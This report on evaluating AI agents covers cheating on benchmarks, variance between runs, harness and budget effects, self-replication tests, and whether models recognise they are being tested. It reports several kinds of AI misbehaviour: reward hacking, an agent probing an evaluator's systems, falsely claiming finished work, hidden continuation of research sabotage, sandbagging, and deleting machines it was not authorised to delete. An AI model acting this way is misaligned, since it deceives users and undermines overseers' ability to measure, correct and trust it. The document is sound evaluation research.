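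A faulty task can provoke cheating. AISI once set up a test incorrectly, leaving it with no legitimate solution. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI says it could have worked against less secure systems.

Cheating does not consistently rise or fall as models become more capable. AISI saw no clear trend, and the studies that Rogero collects disagree. Cursor found that more capable models cheated more, except in the GPT series. ImpossibleBench, which uses tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, found a similar pattern, except in Claude models. In SpecBench, a test of long programming tasks, more capable models cheated less. AISI suspects that the details of a model's training have a large effect on cheating.

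### How GPT-5.4's estimate fell from 13 hours to 6

METR added GPT-5.4 to its page of time horizons on 10 April 2026. According to OpenAI's playbook on third-party evaluations, the initial results pointed to a horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which the model scored well by a shortcut without accomplishing the task. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

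Only the scores of the suspect runs differed between the two calculations, not the model's behaviour. Relatively few scores need to change to produce such a drop. Suppose the model's curve had a steepness of β = 0.6, close to the value for Claude Opus 4.6. The model would pass about 61% of tasks that take people six hours if its horizon were 13 hours, and 50% if its horizon were 6 hours. The horizon therefore falls by more than half if reviewers change about one result in nine from pass to fail on six-hour tasks, with similar changes at other lengths.

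The difference is also large compared with the pace of progress. Going from 6 hours to 13 takes 1.1 doublings, or three to five months at the recent doubling times of 89 to 131 days on METR's suite. Someone comparing GPT-5.4's uncorrected figure with another model's corrected one could mistake a difference in scoring for a new generation of models.

By counting a cheating run as a failure, METR in effect assumes that the model could not have completed the task properly. Other rules make other assumptions. Let *s* be the share of runs in which the model passes without cheating, *c* the share in which it cheats, and *q* the chance that it would have passed those runs without the shortcut. Its pass rate without the shortcut would be

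*s* + *cq*.

METR's rule sets *q* to 0, while counting cheating as success sets it to 1. Discarding the cheating runs has the same effect as setting *q* to the pass rate in the remaining runs, *s*/(1 − *c*).

Suppose a model makes six attempts at a task. It passes one properly, fails two and cheats on three. Its pass rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, as it does under METR's rule, 67% if cheating counts as success, and 33% if evaluators discard the three runs with cheating. If the model cheats on all six attempts, discarding them leaves no data on that task.

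This happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic harness. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The resulting estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The other two rules gave estimates of 11.3 and 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest estimate would put the model behind Claude Mythos. METR had to rely instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend, and it concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones at software and research tasks.

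### Inability, unwillingness or an unclear instruction

The right value of *q* depends on why the model cheated. It may have cheated because it was stuck. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which some models cheated on harder versions of tasks but not on the standard versions. If models cheat mainly when they have run out of other ideas, *q* is close to 0 and METR's rule is about right.

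A model may also be able to do the work but take the shortcut anyway, perhaps because similar shortcuts earned high scores in training. Counting the run as a failure then understates its skill. Evaluators can't rely on an instruction to prevent cheating. METR tried several wordings in 2025, and none came close to stopping it, according to results that Rogero reproduces. Models cheated in 80% of runs with the original instruction, and adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%. The rate was 70% when METR asked them not to "reward hack" and 95% when it asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended. If each percentage comes from about 20 runs, as seems likely from the round numbers, the differences are too small to rank the wordings.

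The instruction "do not cheat" doesn't specify what counts as cheating. When AISI asked models about their runs afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often admitted the action but described it as allowed, and AISI thinks some of them may have genuinely misunderstood the rules. In Thaman's study, 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit justification, which often presented the exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem. If the instruction was unclear, the run is poor evidence about the skill being tested and should count as neither a pass nor a failure. The evaluator should rewrite the instruction and rerun the task for every model in the comparison.

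An agent can follow every rule and still get a misleading score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent must discover an efficient way to sort data. The best known answer is public. The agent submitted that answer, showed no sign of having searched for it independently, and received full marks. The answer would satisfy a user who wanted the data sorted, but the score is not evidence that the agent can discover such a method itself.

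Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks for shortcuts of this kind. They asked whether the benchmark made a shortcut available, whether the agent used it, and whether the result earned credit. If an agent opens a hidden file but doesn't use it, its score would therefore not count as misleading. In one benchmark, Frontier Science, they found evidence of available shortcuts and reward hacking in 67% of the transcripts. The rates they highlight are for the worst cases and don't represent all 15 benchmarks.

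To measure the damage, Shao and colleagues subtract the score on a task without the shortcut from the score with it:

*G* = *S*(exploit) − *S*(intended).

Where the comparison was possible, *G* ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. On a task with a maximum score of 1, a *G* of 1.00 means the agent scored zero without the shortcut.

Evaluators often can't tell from a transcript why a model cheated. The Decoder reports that in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote down no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of forbidden actions in 40% of cases. Shao and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem, because an evaluator who closes the loophole and reruns the task can estimate *q* directly, whether the model was stuck, took the easy way or misread the rules.

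Such reruns can be difficult. Rogero describes how the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions, and the agents then looked for ways around the block. An evaluator may need several rounds of repairs, as BenchJack did, and on METR's longest tasks each round is slow and expensive. Until the reruns are done, counting cheating as failure is a sensible default. It also addresses CAISI's concern that giving credit for exploits puts models that keep to the intent of the task at a disadvantage.

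The cheating rate is worth reporting even when a pass rate corrected for cheating is available. A company that plans to let an agent work unsupervised needs to know how often the agent takes forbidden shortcuts, and the corrected pass rate doesn't show this.

### Whether to publish both figures

OpenAI argues that evaluators should say which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on the decision. For example, a reader who sees only "6 hours" for GPT-5.4 cannot tell that reviewers' decisions about some runs cut the estimate by more than half, or that an evaluator with a more lenient definition of cheating might have published a figure near 13 hours.

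The corrected figure is not a firm lower limit either, because it is too high if reviewers missed some of the cheating. It could also be too low, since the model might have been able to complete some of the disqualified tasks properly. Publishing the number of disqualified runs would help readers judge both risks.

The main argument against publishing both figures is that people will quote whichever suits them. The uncorrected figure is usually higher, so it is more attractive to a developer promoting a model or a campaigner warning about it. It also includes credit for work the agent did not do. Printing 6 and 13 side by side, as if they were equally good estimates, would make this misuse easy.

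It is better to report the corrected figure first, then the uncorrected one to show how much the result depends on reviewers' decisions. For GPT-5.4, an evaluator can do this in one line by writing "about 6 hours, or 13 if exploits count as successes." GPT-5.6 Sol's two figures, however, differ by a factor of 24, which is too much for either to serve as the main result. Evaluators can also list the types of cheating and the number of runs affected without describing the exploits in enough detail for others to copy them.

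## Repeated runs, tool setups and computing budgets

Even when the tasks are sound and the agent doesn't cheat, a published pass rate measures one model in one harness with one token budget, often from a single run of each task.

### Why identical runs differ

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary when nothing in the setup changes. They tested three freely downloadable models in two harnesses, each at two settings, and ran the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times in each of the 12 combinations, for 60,000 runs in all. Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. The programming model DeepSWE-preview, for example, scored from 28.8% to 32.4% in one harness. A developer who ran the benchmark once before and once after a change could therefore see a three-point gain even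 if the change had done nothing.

Some of this variation is deliberate. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then draws one at random. Raising the temperature setting makes unlikely tokens come up more often, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely one. Outputs can still vary at temperature 0 because servers group requests into batches of changing size and split the arithmetic between processors, which changes the rounding errors. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny error can change which one the model picks.

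Setting the temperature to 0 did not make scores more stable. The standard deviation between runs was 1.0 to 1.8 points, compared with 0.7 to 1.5 points at the models' usual settings. In one harness, temperature 0 also cut DeepSWE-preview's average from 31.4% to 20.4%.

A small difference early in a run can decide the outcome. On one task at temperature 0, the model Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens in two runs, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and later put its code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole folder and solved the task. Bjarnason and colleagues expect results to vary more on longer tasks because each step depends on earlier ones, but they did not test this.

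An agent's results on the same long task can vary between runs. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agents five times each on 108 long professional tasks and classified each result as pass, partial or fail. Even after they removed runs that had failed for technical reasons, 18% to 46% of tasks, depending on the agent, had results in more than one category.

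### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures show how consistently an agent succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent's chance of success on a task is *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k = *p*^*k*.

Evaluators average each measure over all the tasks. Two agents with the same pass rate can then look completely different:

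| Agent | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds half the time on every task | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first agent is better for someone who can check each result and try again. The second suits unattended work, because its owner can learn which tasks to give it.

Evaluators don't know *p* and have to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If *c* of *m* runs succeeded, they consider every possible group of *k* runs and count the groups with at least one success, or with only successes:

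pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*) and pass^k = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With eight successes in ten runs, pass@5 is 100%, because any five runs must include a success. Pass^5 is only 56/252, or 22%.

In the harness used to train it, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%. It solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5), but only 15.5% on all five (pass^5). The stronger model Devstral-2 was more consistent in the harness where it performed better, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

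Pass@k is useful in practice only if a person or program can recognise the successful attempt. A program can often do this when the goal is to break into a computer or make a known test pass. If a person has to read five reports to find the good one, much of the benefit disappears.

The gap is also wide for agents that operate desktop programs. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, found that an agent built on GPT-5 had a pass@10 of about 78% on OSWorld and a pass^10 of about 36%. When they looked for the causes, they found that removing the randomness from token choice made two smaller models more consistent and a third less consistent. All three still failed some tasks they had solved before.

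Rewriting the instructions to spell out what counted as success helped more, raising the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent completed in all three runs from 45% to 58%. The researchers used the scoring programs to write the new instructions, so some of the gain may come from extra hints, though they tried to leave out anything that made a task trivial. Some of an agent's apparent unreliability therefore comes from unclear instructions, which it interprets differently from one run to the next.

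### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs needed to compare two agents depends on the size of the difference, Δ, and on the standard deviation between runs, σ. By the usual standards, an evaluator accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Each agent then needs about

*n* = 2 × (2.8σ/Δ)²

runs of the whole benchmark. The median standard deviation in the 60,000 runs was 1.5 points. At that level, detecting a two-point gain takes 9 runs per agent and detecting a one-point gain takes 36, or 18,000 attempts at individual tasks. For a five-point gain, two runs are enough.

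Nine runs can show that one agent is better than another on these 500 tasks, but not that it is better at programming in general. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. Suppose an evaluator runs *M* tasks *N* times each. If *τ*² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and *v* is the average variance of a single attempt at a task, the variance of the overall pass rate is

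*τ*²/*M* + *v*/(*MN*).

Repeating the same tasks reduces only the variance between runs, not the variance from the choice of tasks. For DeepSWE-preview's score of 34.4%, a single run of 500 tasks gives a 95% interval of about 4 points either way. The standard deviation between runs implies that the two sources of variance are about equal, so even an unlimited number of runs on those tasks would only narrow the interval to about 3 points either way.

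The formula also shows how to divide a fixed number of attempts between tasks and repeated runs. With *MN* fixed, the second part stays the same, and only adding tasks can reduce the first. Attempting 1,000 tasks once each therefore gives a better estimate of the average pass rate than attempting 500 tasks twice each, provided the extra tasks are equally good. Evaluators still need repeated runs to measure consistency.

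A company may care about only one task of its own. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied a single task in which agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. The score is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above one that left on time. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same combination was 0.0107, more than the spread of 0.0095 among the six average scores. When two combinations were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the combinations apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

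Three runs were still worthwhile because keeping the best of three attempts that followed the rules raised the score by 0.0081 compared with a single attempt. A few runs can therefore give a team a better program even if they don't show which agent is better. The team has to check for rule-breaking before choosing a program, because ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on data, including the seven with the highest scores.

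### Measures of reliability

An agent that passes every repeat of a task might still fail if the user phrased the request differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on ideas from aviation and nuclear safety to propose twelve measures of reliability in four groups.

| Group | Test | What the measures cover |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times | Results, kinds of action, order of actions, resources used |
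| Robustness | Rephrase the instructions, make tools fail, change data formats | Success rate compared with normal conditions |
| Predictability | Ask the agent how confident it is | Whether its confidence matches its results and separates successes from failures |
| Safety | Search the transcripts for broken rules | How often the agent breaks rules and how serious the harm is |

One measure of consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² across tasks, where *p* is the fraction of runs in which the agent passes a given task. A task that the agent passes half the time scores 0, one that it passes 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that it always passes or always fails scores 1. An agent that fails every task therefore scores 1, so the measure is meaningful only alongside a pass rate.

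The measures of predictability are also incomplete on their own. If an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time, its confidence is right on average but doesn't help the user decide which results to check.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over about two years on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files. Overall reliability improved only slightly, and much less than accuracy. Newer models broke fewer rules and estimated their average success rate more accurately, but their results were hardly more consistent. Many models handled failing tools well but did worse when the same request was reworded.

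The slow trend depends partly on the definition. AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) also compared successive models. Leaving out tasks that a model never or hardly ever solved, it found that newer models were more consistent on five of six benchmarks. On Rabanser and colleagues' measure, a model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time drops from 1 to 0, although most users would call that progress. Their overall score also weights consistency, robustness and predictability equally and leaves out safety, and they used only one harness per benchmark.

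### How the harness changes a result

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the harness has to shorten the record of earlier steps. If it drops a note that an approach failed, the agent may try that approach again. A harness can also repeat an action after a network error that would otherwise end the run, or offer an editing tool that prevents common mistakes. OpenAI says that a harness that tracks progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a task it never completes with a simpler harness.

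The choice of harness can change a model's score greatly. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% on SWE-bench Verified in one of Bjarnason and colleagues' two harnesses and 34.9% in the other. The first allowed 500 tool calls per run and the second only 100, which may explain part of the gap.

However, the harness often makes little difference. METR's default harnesses include ReAct, a simple loop of acting and reading the result, and Triframe, which adds advice from a second agent before each action. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared them with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. Neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 appeared to do better than METR's harnesses.

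Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses and, unlike earlier studies, also reran each harness unchanged for comparison. Switching harness changed about as many results as a rerun did. The exceptions depended on the model. The harness OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind with one model and 14 points ahead with another. No harness was best for all models, so one that a study finds best for an older model may not suit a newer one.

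Some score differences between harnesses come from differences in speed. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks with time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in the benchmark's own harness, Terminus-2. When Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) allowed 32 times as much time in *Benchmarks as Software*, most of the gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Under the normal limits, more than half of all failed runs had run out of time. The gap matters to a user who needs the work done quickly, but it is weak evidence of whether the model can do the work at all.

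A shared harness is fair for comparing models if it doesn't suit one of them better than the rest, but this is hard to guarantee. OpenAI suggests Codex as a possible shared harness, but it develops Codex for its own models, so comparing models only in Codex could favour OpenAI's. Running every model in two or three harnesses and publishing all the results would be safer.

A harness tailored to each model is suitable for testing a model's best performance or comparing complete products, as long as the evaluator tunes it on tasks that aren't in the evaluation and puts similar effort into tuning it for each model. The result then measures the model and harness together, and a lead of a few points may come entirely from the tuning.

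### Why a score at a fixed budget is a lower bound

OpenAI cites gains of up to 59% when the token budget rises from 10 million to 100 million, with no plateau in that range. The figures come from AISI's tests, in which an agent has to break into simulated networks step by step. If the 59% is a relative gain, an agent that completed 10 steps with the smaller budget would complete about 16 with the larger one.

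One of these networks, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues give results for five models. Three were still improving at 100 million tokens, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off, so performance does not always keep rising with the budget. Sonnet had probably reached the limit of its ability, whereas Mythos Preview was already completing a large share of the steps.

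AISI plots performance against budget by recording how many tokens each run has used when it first succeeds. The score at a given budget is the share of runs that have succeeded within that budget. A run stopped at 10 million tokens counts as a failure even if the agent would have succeeded at 12 million. Because a larger budget can add successes but never remove any, the score at 10 million tokens is a lower bound on the score at 100 million in the same harness, as long as the successes are genuine.

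This reasoning assumes that a success still counts if the agent later changes its answer. In AISI's main experiments, agents could submit many answers and succeeded if any of them was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A user who sees only the final answer may therefore gain less from a larger budget than the curve suggests.

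Fixed token budgets cut off the longest tasks first. In AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a person needs. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long one. For the best models on AISI's hacking tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Among models released in the past year, the trend in time horizon was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An evaluator who keeps an old budget can therefore underestimate both the newest models and the pace of progress.

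More tokens don't help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues compared typical budgets with larger ones on five other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Typical budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
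| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two programming benchmarks are small partly because their typical budgets were already large. Scores on HealthBench hardly improved even with about 600 times as many tokens. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The FrontierMath figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems.

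An evaluator can also divide a budget between several fresh attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short attempts raised the average score to 61%, from 42% for one long attempt with the same total number of tokens, when a question counted as solved if any attempt was correct. On FrontierMath the gain was only 3 points, and three of the newer models did better with one long attempt. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but that beyond a point that varied with the agent and the task, a fresh attempt gained more than continuing the old one.

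### Cost per success

Cost per success is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. An agent with a 5% success rate needs about 20 attempts per success on average, so it may still be dangerous if 20 attempts cost little. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* credits the measure to Irregular, a company that worked with AISI on the tests. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60.

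Suppose an agent succeeds in 5% of short attempts that cost $0.50 each and in 30% of long attempts that cost $10 each. A success costs $10 on average with short attempts and about $33 with long ones, so short attempts are cheaper per success despite their much lower pass rate. But repeating short attempts helps only on tasks that the agent has some chance of solving that way. If the 5% comes from one task in 20 that the agent always solves, repeating the other 19 wastes money. Evaluators should therefore report cost per success for individual tasks or groups of similar ones.

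The harness can affect cost much more than it affects the pass rate. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) found that a success cost 5 to 30 times as much in Claude Code as in the lighter harness pi, at similar success rates. Claude Code sent 12 to 15 times as much fixed text with its requests and took 2 to 7 times as many turns. In one of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's comparisons, a run on the same model cost $0.08 through pi and $1.86 through Claude Code at list prices. Most of that gap arose because pi's runs received the discount for recently processed input far more often.

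As the budget per attempt grows, cost per success usually falls at first because more runs finish, then rises as runs that will fail anyway continue for longer. AISI suggests choosing the budget where this cost is lowest. This is sensible for a company that wants cheap results, but a test of dangerous capabilities may need a larger budget. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only after using between 10 million and 50 million tokens, and a well-funded attacker might pay for those successes even if cheaper ones were available elsewhere.

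## Tests of autonomous behaviour and models that recognise a test

Pass rates measure how well an agent does assigned work. Many worries about agents concern behaviour nobody asked for, such as lying to a user, exceeding instructions or hiding a skill. Evaluators look for such behaviour in staged situations, but the newest models often recognise that these are staged, which makes their good behaviour hard to interpret.

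### Whether an agent could copy itself

Autonomy also depends on capabilities, which are easier to test. *RepliBench*, released by the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025, tests the skills an agent would need to copy itself onto other computers and keep the copies running. Its 86 tasks fall into four areas: obtaining resources, copying the model's own files out of a secured system, installing them on new machines, and staying running there. The agent works in an isolated environment, with simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible.

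The suite tests these steps separately. UK AISI reasons that an agent probably can't replicate on its own if it can't do one of them, but does not claim that an agent could replicate if it passed every task. The agent would still have to chain the steps together. With a 90% chance of success on each of five independent steps, it would complete all five only 59% of the time.

The five models tested in 2025 could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread themselves, and copy model files past simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would keep running. The institute concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

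That conclusion is probably out of date. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a different test, by Palisade Research, in which an agent must break into a computer and leave a working copy of a model there. The success rate of leading models rose from 6% to 81% within a year. In one run, the freely downloadable model Qwen 3.6 copied itself from the United States to Canada, Finland and India, taking about 50 minutes per successful copy. An agent that takes over someone else's computer doesn't need to pass the identity check for renting one, so that obstacle in *RepliBench* may now matter less. However, Palisade used only three targets, each with a vulnerability to find, and well-defended computers could be much harder to break into.

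Both tests measure skill at an assigned task, not whether an agent would copy itself unasked.

### Staged temptations

Propensity tests, unlike skill tests, let the agent choose how to act. In Apollo Research's tests of GPT-5, for example, the model submitted falsified measurements to auditors to avoid regulatory violations and used tools it had explicitly promised not to use.

Another of Apollo's scenarios tests whether an agent admits that a programming task is impossible. According to OpenAI's system card (the safety document that a developer publishes with a model), GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 took no deceptive actions on Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour.

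AISI tests whether models would sabotage research on AI safety. In one version, the model gets a research task. In the other, AISI places the model in the middle of a run where sabotage has already begun and counts how often it continues the sabotage. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never sabotaged the research in the first version and actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs in the second. In 76% of those cases, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but did not disclose it in its messages to the user.

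None of these percentages is the rate a user should expect. Apollo's 29% applies only to impossible tasks, and most programming requests can be fulfilled. If one request in 1,000 were impossible in the same way, GPT-5.5 would lie about such tasks in 290 of every million requests. The real share of impossible requests is unknown, so nobody can convert the test result into a rate for ordinary use.

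The instructions in a scenario also affect how a model behaves. Apollo found that GPT-5's deception depended strongly on the goals it was given, and that statements such as "Your only goal is X" had a significant influence. Instructions may also have influenced Claude Opus 4.6 when Andon Labs had it run a simulated vending-machine business, where it colluded with competitors on prices and lied to customers about refunds. It had been told to do what it takes to maximise profits and that it would be judged solely on its bank balance. Anthropic considers this wording unusually direct, but how much it contributed is uncertain. Companies that give their own agents such instructions should take the result more seriously than those that don't.

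If an evaluator sees no misbehaviour in *n* independent runs, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, the rate could still be 1%, because an agent that misbehaves on average once in 100 runs has a 5% chance of producing 300 clean ones (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This limit applies only to situations like those in the test. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

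### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation tests a new model in conditions closer to ordinary use. It takes real conversations with an existing model, cuts them off partway, and lets the new model continue, so difficult situations come up about as often as they do for real users. To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own past conversations and compared the estimated rates of various kinds of misbehaviour with the real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.5, which means that for half of the categories, the estimate was between a third below and 50% above the real rate.

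Coding agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and systems, so OpenAI has a second model simulate the tools' responses. When a judge model was given a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it picked the simulated run 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its staff used the model. In one case, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, chose three others without asking, and ran a destructive cleanup on those. OpenAI adds that such actions remained rare in absolute terms.

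Replays also gave the models little reason to suspect a test. OpenAI found almost no reasoning about graders or monitoring in the replays, but much more in some of its staged evaluations, especially those with impossible programming tasks. However, a replayed conversation that began with an older model can't contain a situation that only a more capable model would get into.

### What Apollo's sandbagging test supports

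In Apollo's main sandbagging test of GPT-5.5, the model had an incentive to score below 50% because a higher score put its release or knowledge at risk, but it scored 99.6%. In two simpler versions, it scored 100% with and without the incentive. Apollo had found sandbagging on at least one task of this kind in every earlier OpenAI model it tested, so the tests can detect the behaviour.

The accuracy figure is good evidence that GPT-5.5 did not hold back in these tests. This seems true even of the runs without clear signs of suspicion, which made up 48% of the runs with the incentive. If every wrong answer came from that group, the group's accuracy would still be about 99.2%.

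GPT-5.5 showed signs of suspecting a test in 52% of runs with the incentive and 0% without it, which suggests that the threat itself revealed the test. In some runs, the model mentioned a "sandbagging/deception eval" in its reasoning. Its correct answers therefore can't rule out sandbagging when the incentive is less obvious, but its suspicion isn't evidence that it would sandbag then.

A model that suspects it is being tested can still misbehave. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sandbagged despite showing strong awareness of being tested.

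When Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy again did not drop. The model's reasoning showed awareness of an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The earlier system card gave an overall rate of 22.1% for GPT-5.5, presumably for a different version or mix of tests, so the 16% is comparable only with the 43%. In one sandbagging assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the purpose of the test in about 70% of samples. A model can therefore suspect it is being tested without knowing which behaviour would make it look good.

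Developers can also look for sandbagging without staging a threat. Anthropic had a model grade 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and its training versions, and researchers who reviewed the suspicious ones found no explicit sandbagging. Anthropic also checked about 200 tasks and found eight on which later training versions did clearly worse than earlier ones, as might happen if the model had learned to hide a skill. It attributes most of these to refusals, near-perfect scores or a quirk in short runs. It has no clear explanation for two tasks on chemical, biological or similar risks, but suspects harmless variation. It acknowledges that both checks could miss subtle sandbagging if the model never wrote down its intention.

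### How well models can tell a test from real use

An evaluator can measure recognition directly by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions per transcript, such as whether the interaction came from a benchmark, or whether it came from a live product. The transcript's score is the share of answers that pointed to a test, from 0 to 1.

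The main result is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = P(*s*_test > *s*_real) + ½ P(*s*_test = *s*_real).

Guessing gives a score of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 12 models scored from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

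An AUROC near 0.88 would allow a model to notice, for example, 80% of tests while mistaking 20% of real conversations for tests. Suppose such a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases where it suspects nothing and never where it suspects a test. It would then misbehave in 2% of tests and 8% of real conversations, so an evaluation could understate misbehaviour by a factor of four. But the example assumes that the model considers whether it is being tested without being asked, and that it changes its behaviour completely when it suspects a test.

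The scores also depend on which transcripts the researchers collected. Three-quarters of the test transcripts are chats, compared with just over half of the real ones, so a rule that labelled every chat a test and every agent run real would reach an AUROC of 0.60.

Li and colleagues found a less obvious bias, in which scores depend on which model wrote the transcript. They had six models judge real-use transcripts from all six. Every judge rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. Their average score was 0.41, where lower means more realistic, compared with 0.53 for GPT models and 0.60 for Gemini models. Which model wrote the transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have accounted for none. If most of the real transcripts in a collection come from Claude, models will look better at recognising tests than if most come from Gemini.

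This bias can change the ranking of models. Replacing the last few messages with text from the judge did not remove the bias, so Li and colleagues recommend using real transcripts from the same family as the model under test. They offer a statistical correction for cases where no such transcripts are available, but the range from 0.76 to 0.89 does not include this correction.

Some models that appear to recognise a test are only recognising its format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 freely downloadable models, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.714 at telling tests from real requests. When tests could look like casual messages and real requests could look like benchmark questions, the best score fell to 0.622. Some models that had done well dropped to chance because they had been classifying prompts by layout.

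### Recognition that a model does not mention

Evaluators more often count how many runs contain an explicit remark about being tested. AISI compared this count with direct questioning for three Claude models, and Anthropic published the results:

| Model | Mentions a test unprompted | Recognises a single test when asked | Picks the test out of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 15% | 62% |
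| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 45.5% | 80% |

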